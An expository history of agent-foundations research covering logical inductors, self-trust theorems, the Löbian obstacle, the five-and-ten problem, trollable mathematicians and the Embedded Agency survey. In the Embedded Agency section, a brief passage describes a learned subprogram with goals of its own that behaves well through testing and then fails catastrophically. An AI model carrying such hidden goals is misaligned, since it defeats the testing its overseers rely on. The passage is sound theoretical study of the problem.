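In the comments on Yuan's summary of the paper, readers also discussed whether anyone could direct an inductor to look for evidence about a particular claim. Mike Shulman thought that nobody could. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming, which matters because a decision-maker needs to spend its limited thinking time on the questions that affect its choice.

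### What the prices learn

Most of the theorems are proved by supposing that the prices lack some good property and then describing a trader that would profit from the fault. The table gives four examples. The proofs in the paper use gradual versions of these traders.

| Fault in the prices | How a trader profits | What the prices must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The price of a sentence keeps moving between less than 0.40 and more than 0.60 | It buys one share when the price is low, sells it when the price is high, and repeats | Settle on a limit |
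| A sentence stays at 0.90 after its proof appears | It pays 90 cents each day for a share worth $1 | Approach 1 |
| Exactly one of three sentences is true, but their prices sum to 1.20 | It sells one share of each for $1.20 and owes $1 | Approach a sum of 1 |
| The price approaches 0, but the axioms can't refute the sentence | It buys one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, which costs less than $1 for shares that could all be worth $1 | Keep a limit above 0 |

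The first of these theorems shows that the probability of every sentence converges, including sentences that the axioms leave undecided. Arguments like the second and third show that the limits are coherent. These results cover everything Demski's approximation achieved in the limit.

Logical inductors are also inductively coherent, so they recognise many patterns before they can check them. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although the axioms can't prove this in general. The inductor's price on day n for "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still approaches 1, and its prices for the three outputs sum to nearly 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

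The theorem for sequences that look random uses an idea similar to the irreducible patterns of the Benford test, except that the methods for picking out sentences can also depend continuously on the market's prices. If such a sequence is easy to write down and has frequency p, then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches p. So if very late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that such a digit is a 7. With this theorem and the ones about limits, a single algorithm had both properties that the 2015 work had achieved only separately.

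A stronger version covers some sequences in which the frequency of true sentences never settles. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether a certain late digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. But if the group of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true, so one half looks badly wrong. The stronger theorem therefore tests only selections spread out enough for the results of earlier sentences to be known in time for later ones. In those selections the frequency of true sentences is one half, and the inductor learns to assign that probability.

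David Corfield commented on Yuan's post that an account of mathematical belief should explain why mathematicians trust certain analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that an inductor would learn some of them. For example, if two sequences of hard claims are easy to write down and usually agree with each other, the prices of one will come to influence the prices of the other. Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies match up two lists of sentences so neatly.

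The last row of the table shows how logical inductors deal with the conflict that Sawin and Demski found. Like Demski's prior, they keep some doubt about every claim that the axioms leave undecided, so they never become certain of some true general laws, such as the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer.

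The paper lists seventeen properties that people had wanted in such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and used those two to prove formal versions of ten others. The algorithm lacks three more: certainty about true general laws, efficiency, and the ability to focus on claims that matter for a decision. They consider it unclear how well the algorithm handles the last two, which are reasoning about impossible suppositions and giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

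### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can express claims about its prices. The inductor then has to give those claims prices too. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to do this accurately. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be a sequence of sentences that is easy to write down, and let a and b be two probabilities. There are margins δ<sub>n</sub> and errors ε<sub>n</sub>, both of which shrink towards zero, such that:

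- If P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) lies between a + δ<sub>n</sub> and b − δ<sub>n</sub>, the inductor gives "a < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b" a probability above 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>.
- If P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) lies below a − δ<sub>n</sub> or above b + δ<sub>n</sub>, it gives that statement a probability below ε<sub>n</sub>.

The 2013 reflection principle required complete certainty and could hold in only one direction. This version holds in both directions because it allows small errors each day. It also applies to probabilities that a program can calculate, which the 2013 result didn't provide.

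The inductor handles versions of the liar sentence much as the earlier systems did. Let χ<sub>n</sub> be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below 0.8". The price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows, because traders would buy the sentence if its price were reliably lower and sell it if its price were reliably higher. The price gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side it will fall on.

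### Trust in its future beliefs

The theorems about future beliefs come closest to the original problem of self-trust. One of them is that the probability the inductor gives a sentence today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give that sentence on some later day. For example, if the inductor thinks it is equally likely to give the sentence a probability of 0.9 or 0.3 next year, it should give the sentence about 0.6 now.

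The self-trust theorem says roughly that

P<sub>now</sub>(φ, given that P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) is at least about p.

So if the inductor conditions on later giving φ a probability above 95 per cent, its current conditional probability for φ is at least about 95 per cent, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low.

The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p" with a gradual one, because the simple version would sometimes be wrong. Suppose φ is equivalent to "the later probability of φ is below 0.5". If the inductor learns that the later probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, and it shouldn't trust its later self. If it learns only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it can sensibly assign φ a probability of about 0.5. The gradual condition lets the theorem cover the second case without requiring trust in the first.

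This is a partial answer to the Löbian obstacle, because it gives the inductor a probabilistic form of the trust that proof-based agents couldn't justify. But the theorem concerns the same inductor on a later day, and a successor might have a different design. The guarantee is also approximate and has no limit on the error on any given day. MIRI had originally wanted proofs because small risks add up over many rewrites. Knowing that the error eventually shrinks to zero, an agent still couldn't work out how much risk it would take in its next hundred rewrites.

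The theorems don't resolve the procrastination paradox either. They describe what the inductor believes, and the paradox is about an agent that uses its beliefs to decide whether to press a button. To find out whether an agent with these beliefs would keep waiting, someone would first have to specify how it makes decisions.

Garrabrant and his colleagues spent the six months after February cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public. The paper came out in September 2016. According to the history, the first construction that passed the Benford test and had coherent limits already had "basically all the properties" in the final paper. Garrabrant describes his goal before February as combining those two properties, and doesn't mention looking for a reasoner that could trust itself. So the most useful result on self-trust since 2013 seems to have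 come from work on guessing the digits of large numbers.

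## Problems found by putting logical inductors to use

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, but it doesn't choose actions. A simple agent could use it to estimate the payoff of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that such an agent can fail even when choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

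### Judging an action that the agent never takes

Suppose the agent faces this choice every day, and takes the $5 only if the inductor's estimate of its payoff is higher given that it takes the $5 than given that it takes the $10. There is a logical inductor with which the agent settles on taking the $5, although we would expect it to learn to take the $10.

The failure comes from conditional bets. If the condition of such a bet turns out to be false, both sides get their money back. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes two bets each day:

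- If the agent takes the $5, its payoff will be $5.
- If the agent takes the $10, its payoff will be $0.

The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. The trader's first bet was accurate. Its second bet, that taking the $10 would yield $0, is never settled because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Nobody can profit by betting against the second claim, because those bets are never settled either. The market therefore meets the logical induction criterion even though its estimate for the $10 stays wrong forever.

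The same problem arises without an inductor. Demski and Garrabrant, who cite a 2013 note by Fallenstein on this choice, describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each option would pay. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more than the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

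1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axiom system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

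In the work on successors, Löb's theorem prevented an agent from proving something it needed, but here it provides a proof the agent would be better off not having.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't prevent this mistake. They are answering the common suggestion that an agent would avoid it because it can never know its own hardware perfectly. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can still make the mistake when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty can also produce absurd estimates. For example, an agent that almost always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it would expect a right turn to go badly for reasons unrelated to the road.

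In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat, who later solved one of the problems described below, agreed that proof-based methods could fix this example. It would be enough for the inductor to follow the rules of "and", "or" and "not" and to give probability 1 to everything already proved. But the example stands for harder choices, where the agent can't prove in time what its actions would lead to and has to learn from experience.

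### Why occasional experiments are not enough

An agent can get that experience by sometimes taking actions it would otherwise avoid. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action that the inductor gives a probability below some small number ε. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent can never become almost certain that it will leave the $10 behind, because it would then take the $10. The agent therefore sometimes takes the $10, which settles the bets about it, and learns to take it on all but about 1 per cent of days.

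One commenter suggested requiring only that the market assign each action a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the action.

Experiments can be dangerous. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions with ε at 1 per cent might deliberately take about ten bad actions, and one of those could be a disaster. Experiments can also mislead the agent, because an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit.

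To show this, Garrabrant added a reward for being predictable. Ignoring a scaling factor, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability the inductor assigns to the agent taking the $5. The table gives the payoffs for two habits when ε is 1 per cent.

| The agent's habit | Probability of taking the $5 | Payoff if it takes the $5 | Payoff if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
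| Almost always the $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Almost always the $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

The inductor can't distinguish experimental days from other days, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes that day. Taking the $10 bill therefore always looks $5 better than taking the $5 bill. The agent ends up habitually taking the $10 bill and earns about $11 a day, although habitually taking the $5 bill would earn about $104.

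Garrabrant compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards the kind of person who leaves some money behind. Philosophers have debated that problem since 1969, so this difficulty is also much older than logical induction. In Garrabrant's version, the predictor knows no more than the agent does, and a learning process leads the agent to the worse habit.

Benson-Tilsen tried a different repair in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) His traders receive a possible action as input and predict what would follow from it, so the agent gets a separate forecast for each action. But the market can score the traders only on the action the agent takes. He thought the scheme would "probably" produce the same false estimates, and offered it as a baseline.

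### Deciding as if the agent did not yet know

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns information that an agent would have been better off ignoring. Demski and Garrabrant explain it with a card game in which Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p<sup>2</sup> dollars.

If Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only give a probability of 1/2 that it is high, and she loses 25 cents each time. Before the deal she would like to commit to hiding every card, but once she sees a low card, she is tempted to show it.

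In Garrabrant's version, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent again takes a $5 or $10 bill. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

- When the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing from the predictor's opinion, so it takes the $10.
- When the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it takes the $10 again.

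The predictor foresees this, so the agent averages about $10. An agent that took the $5 whenever the bit was 0 would average $57.50, receiving $5 half the time and $110 the other half. An agent that hadn't yet learned the bit would therefore want to replace its own decision rule, which matters for self-trust because a tiling agent is supposed to approve of keeping its rule.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, handles the card game by choosing the policy that looked best before any observation. A Bayesian agent can do this by evaluating policies with its prior. A logical inductor's beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior, and Garrabrant reported that universal inductors, an attempt to build a suitable prior, didn't work for this purpose.

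The earlier self is also less able to choose well. Suppose an agent will learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and then pick one of two actions. The later self only has to compare the two actions, while the earlier self has to choose an action for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, which gives it 2<sup>1024</sup> policies to compare.

The basic dilemma was known by 2009, when another version appeared under the name "counterfactual mugging". Applying the updateless solution to mathematical facts also raises the question of what an agent should have believed before it worked them out. Any reasoner with limited time faces that question, whether or not it uses a market.

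### How true theorems can mislead a Bayesian

Demski had been looking for a way to treat the discovery of a proof as an ordinary Bayesian update, so that an agent could revise its mathematical beliefs in a way its earlier self would endorse. But in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* he proved that someone who chooses which proofs to show such an agent can push its beliefs up and down as much as they like without telling it anything false.

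The post includes a simple version of the argument, due mainly to Garrabrant. It concerns a mathematician who assigns computable probabilities that respect "and", "or" and "not", and who gives every theorem a probability above zero. Let x be a sentence the mathematician is uncertain about.

1. There must be some theorem t that the mathematician would consider at most 50 per cent likely if x were true. If every theorem got more than 50 per cent, every refutable sentence would get less, and a program could use these probabilities to separate the two groups. Logicians already knew that no program can do this.
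2. The troll proves to the mathematician that x implies t. This is a theorem, because anything implies a theorem.
3. The mathematician rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false. These make up at least half the weight of x, and the cases in which x is false keep all their weight. So the odds of x fall by at least half.
4. The troll repeats this with new theorems. If x starts at even odds, ten rounds leave it with a probability below 0.1 per cent.

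To raise the probability of x, the troll uses the same method to lower the probability of "not x". If the axioms never settle x, the troll can keep raising and lowering its probability forever. If x has a proof that the mathematician hasn't seen, the troll can still make them almost certain that x is false until the proof appears.

Demski gives an example from real mathematics: the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, the result that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. A troll searches for many such implications that all shift belief in the same direction.

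Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unlucky order. His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result suggesting that manipulating beliefs through the order of proofs is fairly easy. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he wrote that the theorem cast doubt on some assumptions behind his approach.

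Logical inductors avoid this weakness because their probabilities converge whatever order the proofs arrive in, but to do this they give up Bayesian updates. Demski's proof needs only computable probabilities, Bayes' rule and a fact about theorems that logicians had known for decades, so it doesn't rely on inductors.

### Eisenstat's answer

*An Untrollable Mathematician*, by Demski, presents a Bayesian reasoner found by Eisenstat that resists this manipulation. Eisenstat adapted Demski's 2012 prior, which draws sentences at random and keeps those that don't contradict the earlier ones. Eisenstat's version checks only for contradictions that follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can do in finite time.

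He also changed the meaning of the random sequence, which the reasoner now treats as the order in which it will be shown true sentences. When someone shows it a proof of "x implies t", it updates both on the sentence being true and on the fact that this sentence came next.

Suppose each draw picks x with probability at least 0.1 per cent and "not x" with probability at least 0.05 per cent. Until x is settled, either could be announced next, so the probability of x stays between 0.1 and 99.95 per cent, however many implications the troll proves.

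The probabilities also converge. For any sentence x, we can choose a finite set of sentences so large that the reasoner expects an announcement of x or "not x" before almost anything outside the set. Eventually the reasoner has seen every logical relation within the set that it will ever see, so later theorems can barely change the probability of x. The final probabilities depend only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees every theorem, the final probabilities are coherent.

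Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, found two limits to this protection. The chances of drawing each sentence sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1 per cent or more. For all but finitely many sentences, the guarantee therefore allows the reasoner's probability to swing between 1 and 99 per cent. The reasoner also never learns that someone is selecting its evidence, so even after a thousand theorems that all count against x, it expects the next announcement to be a random draw.

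Eisenstat's prior shows that convergence and Bayesian updating can coexist. It uses an idea from 2012, not the market construction of 2016. Demski still called logical induction "the gold standard" for logical uncertainty, because Eisenstat's prior has fewer of the other properties researchers wanted.

### Why trusted beliefs do not justify a successor

The self-trust theorem shows that an inductor defers to its own later beliefs. But building a successor is an action, and an agent has to compare that action with ones it won't take. The agent has no record of what happens when it runs code it has never run. The five-and-ten problem therefore returns in a more serious form, since the agent may need to compare many possible rewrites of itself and can try only a few. A future self with accurate beliefs could still use a bad decision rule.

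A 2018 theorem about tiling with logical inductors assumes a lot to make a small advance. The agent chooses between two actions at each step, and its payoff is a known, computable function of the whole sequence of actions. In this setting, the theorem shows that, in the limit, the agent expects to do at least as well by keeping its own future choices as by letting another program choose for a fixed number of steps.

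The proof extends trust one step at a time. The agent trusts its next choice, then uses its prediction of what it will believe tomorrow to trust the choice after that, and so on. Each restriction in the theorem marks a place where the argument would otherwise fail:

- **The payoff depends only on the actions.** The agent can work out what a different action would have paid, which removes the five-and-ten problem. But this leaves no room for a predictor whose forecast depends on how the agent makes decisions, so the agent gets Newcomb's problem wrong.
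- **The other program must be simple.** The agent has to be able to calculate the program's actions in advance, so the program can't respond to complicated surroundings or to the inductor's own prices. A successor worth building would usually do both.
- **The number of steps is fixed.** The agent's estimates have to be accurate after every possible recent history. There are 1,024 histories of ten steps and more than a million of twenty. If the number of steps grows with time, new histories may appear faster than the inductor learns to judge them.
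- **The traders must know the past actions.** An inductor doesn't direct its attention, so without this list its traders might never find the sentences that describe the agent's own situation.

The theorem also assumes that the agent expects the same payoff from "whatever I choose" as from the specific action it goes on to choose. This fails, for example, in an environment that predicts which of two actions the agent will take, then gives a payoff of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent expects 0 from choosing as it usually does but about 1/2 from each specific action, so it has a reason to change its code.

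The limit on steps resembles a problem faced by someone deciding whether to swim to a distant island. They may be sure they would arrive if they kept swimming, but stay on land because they don't quite trust themselves to continue at every stroke. If the island keeps moving away, even a small doubt about each stroke can keep them on land.

Most of these restrictions would affect other learning agents too. Some versions of AIXI also misjudge actions they never take, and can't correct the mistake because they never see the results. The restriction about attention is more specific to logical inductors.

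### Four headings for the open problems

Demski and Garrabrant published their survey *Embedded Agency* in full in November 2018 and later added a section on self-reference and more on logical uncertainty. The survey sorts the open problems under four headings.

| Heading | Central question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How can an agent compare actions when its choice is one more fact about the world? | The five-and-ten problem, updateless choice about mathematical facts |
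| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world larger than itself? | Logical uncertainty, the agent's place in its own model |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent rely on a smarter successor to pursue its goals? | The Löbian obstacle, the procrastination paradox, specifying goals |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent stop its own parts from working against it? | A search that finds a program with goals of its own |

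The survey describes itself as largely a reorganisation of the 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The agenda already had headings for decision theory, realistic world-models, error tolerance and value specification, but its contents list has none for subsystem alignment.

That problem arises when an agent searches a large space of programs for one that performs well. The winning program may pursue a goal of its own, which only has to match the agent's on the cases the agent checked. Demski and Garrabrant show why testing offers little protection, using an argument that doesn't involve logical induction, proof or self-trust. Suppose a program should always output 1, and a single 0 would be catastrophic. Some programs output 1 for an extremely long time before their first 0. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of program length, so no practical number of tests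 can rule out a late failure.

Robust delegation also includes the difficulty of stating a goal well enough for a powerful agent to pursue it. One proposal, quantilisation, has an agent choose at random from the best few options in a trusted set instead of taking the best one. If the agent's estimates are too high by at most $1 on average across the set, choosing from the top 10 per cent limits the expected overestimate to $10. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that such an agent would tile, because it has no particular reason to give its successor the same cautious rule.

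"Embedded Agency" argues that its four headings describe parts of one problem and gives several links between them. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear what the agent's choice controls. An agent that can't foresee every situation can't choose a policy for all of them in advance, so updateless decision theory needs a better account of world-models. An agent that learns in a non-Bayesian way may act against its own later plans, which makes delegation harder. And an agent that delegates by splitting a task among many copies of itself may create parts with conflicting goals.

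These links between subjects run in several directions, and they don't imply that anyone had to solve the problems in the order they appeared. Demski and Garrabrant say the overlap with the older agenda exists because both lists came from looking for the most confusing features of real-world agents.

### Work since 2018

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality for agents that face one decision after another and can't work out every logical consequence. In this theory, each hypothesis pairs recommended actions with promised rewards. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose high promised rewards it actually receives. In the five-and-ten problem, some hypothesis pairs taking the $10 with a promised reward of $10. The agent eventually tests this hypothesis and receives the $10.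 The theory's criterion for rationality therefore depends on the results of the actions agents take, and it doesn't require a correct estimate for every action they reject.

Demski returned to tiling in 2024, which led to *Understanding Trust*, his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport. He has lost interest in approaches based on the Löbian obstacle because he thinks results about probability can be strong enough and can be reached through solutions that are less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

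He still expects arguments like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's lemma. According to this lemma, if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it also proves x. The proof is shorter than Löb's:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well. The theory can therefore prove □x → □(□x → x).
2. Together with the starting assumption, this gives □x → x.
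3. The theory can check that proof, so it proves □(□x → x).
4. By the starting assumption, it proves x.

This proof needs no self-referential sentence, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x. Then the lemma's assumption holds, so every member cooperates.

In an exchange with Demski, one researcher questioned whether research on self-trust should aim at agents that can rewrite themselves completely, suggesting that an AI whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed might be easier to make safe and still be very capable. Demski answered that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. This is the problem of subsystem alignment. If he is right, keeping the outer algorithm fixed would not by itself remove the need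 to understand self-modifying agents.

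## Could the later problems have been found without the earlier results?

The 2018 theorem about tiling came after logical induction, and so did the first surveys that listed subsystem alignment as an open problem. Nobody could have stated the theorem without logical inductors, but anyone could have noticed the problem of subsystem alignment without them. The order of events is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much of the research had to happen in that order. A later step can depend on an earlier one in four ways:

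- Its statement may use concepts from the earlier step. The 2018 theorem describes what a logical inductor expects, so someone had to define logical inductors first.
- Its solution may borrow a tool. Fallenstein found an inductively coherent program by modifying Demski's prior.
- An earlier failure may have directed attention to it. Christiano and his colleagues looked for reflective probabilities because proof-based agents had run into the Löbian obstacle.
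- It may simply have come later. The Benford test is more recent than the procrastination paradox, but it uses nothing from it.

If a problem can't be stated without a new concept, someone has to come up with that concept before anyone can work on the problem. A borrowed tool may be available from another field. An earlier result can also draw attention to a problem, which affects when people start working on it, but they could have started sooner if something else had interested them in it. To classify a link between an earlier result and a later problem, we therefore need to know what the older literature already contained.

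### Löb's theorem and the Gödel machine

Löb published his theorem in 1955 to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence H equivalent to "H is provable" is itself provable. By the definition of H, the theory proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H. Logicians therefore had all the mathematics behind the Löbian obstacle, but they weren't studying machines that act on their own proofs.

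Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that can rewrite its own code. Its initial program has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, environment and utility function. The machine can replace any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search, even counting the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine accepts is better than waiting for another.

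Schmidhuber knew that Gödel's results limit a Gödel machine, which has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. He thought this shouldn't worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But he presented it as a limit on individual rewrites, while the Löbian obstacle blocks a general form of argument. He also pointed out, correctly, that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later rewrites that follow from it, because the utility of a rewrite includes its later consequences. The machine still has to find that proof, though, and the obvious way is to argue that its successor will accept only rewrites it has proved useful, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

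One of his own examples could have exposed the difficulty. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. But a faster search helps only if the rewrites it finds are improvements, and if the machine tries to establish that by trusting its own proofs, it runs into Löb's theorem.

Someone who read Schmidhuber's paper with Löb's theorem in mind could have found the obstacle in 2003, nine years before MIRI's first workshop on it. The missing step was to ask whether the machine could use its designer's argument about itself.

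### Older relatives of the procrastination paradox

The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a very similar paradox, best known from a 1993 paper. It arises when each person in an endless queue says, "Everyone behind me is saying something untrue."

1. Suppose that one person's statement is true. Then everyone behind them is saying something untrue.
2. The next person in the queue says that everyone further back is saying something untrue. By line 1 this is correct, so the next person's statement is true, which contradicts line 1.
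3. So nobody's statement is true. But then everyone is right about the people behind them, which is another contradiction.

To adapt the queue example to the button, suppose each agent presses the button exactly when no later agent will. If one agent presses it, no later agent does. But then the next agent also has no later agent who will press it, so that agent must press it, which is a contradiction. If no agent presses it, every agent should have, so no pattern of presses fits the rule. The agents in the procrastination paradox avoid this contradiction because they act on what they can prove about later agents, not on what those agents will do, and what they prove is false.

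In 1985, Vann McGee proved the corresponding result in logic. He studied theories of arithmetic that contain a predicate resembling truth and meet a few conditions. One condition is that if the theory proves a claim, it also proves that the claim is true. Another is that if every instance of a general claim about numbers is true, the general claim is true. McGee showed that any such theory proves, for some property, that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, but also proves that some number lacks it. The theory may still be consistent, but then all its models are nonstandard. The Procrastination Theorem, which Yudkowsky wrote up, establishes the same conclusion for infinite sequences of theories.

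Neither philosopher was writing about agents, successors or the choice of when to act. Still, the Procrastination Theorem involves only theories, soundness and models, so a logician could have stated and perhaps proved it in the 1980s. The work on the Löbian obstacle contributed by giving people a reason to pay attention to such sequences.

The Löbian obstacle also contributed to probabilistic reflection by drawing researchers' attention to it. The 2013 result combines Tarski's theorem from the 1930s, a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941, and the definition of coherence that Gaifman gave in 1964. None of these came from research on self-modifying agents.

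The main tool used for reflective oracles, Kakutani's theorem, came from the work on probabilistic reflection, but it could have come from game theory. John Nash had used the theorem in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria, and reflective oracles turned out to be useful for describing those equilibria.

By contrast, the later problems involving the procrastination paradox could not have been stated without the earlier results. Fallenstein's 2014 report and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* each apply the paradox to a particular system, and no older work could have replaced the results they build on.

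### What philosophers already knew about logical uncertainty

In 1950, Good noticed that coherence requires knowing every logical consequence. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he also proposed a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet. Gaifman's 1964 definition covered only a reasoner with unlimited time.

In 1967, Ian Hacking approached the problem through betting. Suppose a reasoner gives a late digit of π a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, and a bookmaker has calculated that it is a 7. The bookmaker can pay the reasoner 10 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7, and is certain to gain 90 cents. By de Finetti's standard, which rules out every Dutch book, the reasoner is irrational, even though 10 per cent was a sensible guess. Hacking wanted a weaker standard that would allow this kind of loss, and Ellery Eells called for one again in 1990 after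 finding flaws in Hacking's version.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but close in spirit to their own. Hacking lacked a good way to say which losses a limited reasoner should avoid. Their answer is that it should avoid unlimited losses to any gambler who can work out the bets quickly. They reached this answer without using theories of self-trust, drawing partly on a 2013 argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that any account of logical uncertainty has to consider how hard things are to compute.

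Most of the seventeen properties listed in *Logical Induction* were also old ideas, for which the paper cites work from before 2012. For example, it traces the wish for a reasoner that trusts its own methods to David Hilbert in 1902, and the demand that a reasoner take into account the resources that thinking uses to Savage in 1967. One exception is the requirement that a reasoner give a probability above zero to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. The earliest formal statement of this requirement that the authors know of is in Demski's 2012 paper.

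Logical uncertainty didn't depend on probabilistic reflection, and the only known connection between the Benford test and self-trust is Garrabrant's visit to MIRI in August 2014. Inductive coherence depended more on recent work, because its goal came from the Benford test and limit coherence, and its solution came from Demski's prior.

### Gamblers and fixed points before 2016

Taylor suggested continuous gamblers because she knew how reflective oracles worked, but statisticians had used the same idea more than a decade earlier. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game between Skeptic, who bets, Forecaster, who sets the odds, and Reality, who decides what happens. Each round goes as follows:

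1. Skeptic announces a continuous rule S, which gives the number of tickets he will buy at any forecast p. A negative number means that he sells.
2. Forecaster announces a forecast p between 0 and 1.
3. Reality announces y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p).

Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever making a profit. If there is a forecast at which Skeptic's rule is to make no bet, Forecaster announces it. For example, if Skeptic buys 3 − 4p tickets at price p, Forecaster announces 0.75. Otherwise, Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price, because a continuous rule can't switch between buying and selling without passing through zero. Forecaster then announces 1 to a buyer, who pays the full dollar for each ticket, or 0 to a seller, who receives nothing. These are the same three cases in which the market maker of 2016 leaves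 a price unchanged.

Vovk and colleagues had also solved a version of the liar paradox. The statistician Philip Dawid had shown that no forecaster can do well on a sequence in which each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Logical inductors have to use continuous traders because of this same sequence. In the 2005 paper, the forecasts approach 0.5, and Skeptic can't profit because Skeptic's betting rule is continuous, so the bets are almost the same whether a forecast is slightly below 0.5 or slightly above it.

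The method turns laws of probability into forecasting algorithms. For example, events with a forecast of about 30 per cent should happen about 30 per cent of the time. If we can write a continuous betting rule that makes money whenever forecasts break this requirement, then any forecaster the rule can't make money against will meet the requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved most of their theorems in much the same way. The 2005 algorithm was also practical, since it found each forecast by halving an interval ten times. In one test, it received 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts dropped fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again during the ones after stalling near 0.5.

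*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the argument beyond yes-or-no outcomes to cases where a forecast consists of many numbers, again by finding a forecast at which Skeptic doesn't want to bet. *Predictions as statements and decisions* derives the idea from a lemma by Leonid Levin and credits Takemura with a general version in 2004.

This work didn't deal with logic. Reality reveals every answer at the end of the round, so bets never wait years for a proof or stay unsettled forever. The outcomes also have no logical relations to one another. And Forecaster responds to one announced strategy, which may be a mixture of several, whereas a logical inductor has to be safe from every efficient trader at once. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied what was missing. In their survey of related work, they credit a 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets, by Beygelzimer, Langford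 and Pennock, but don't mention defensive forecasting.

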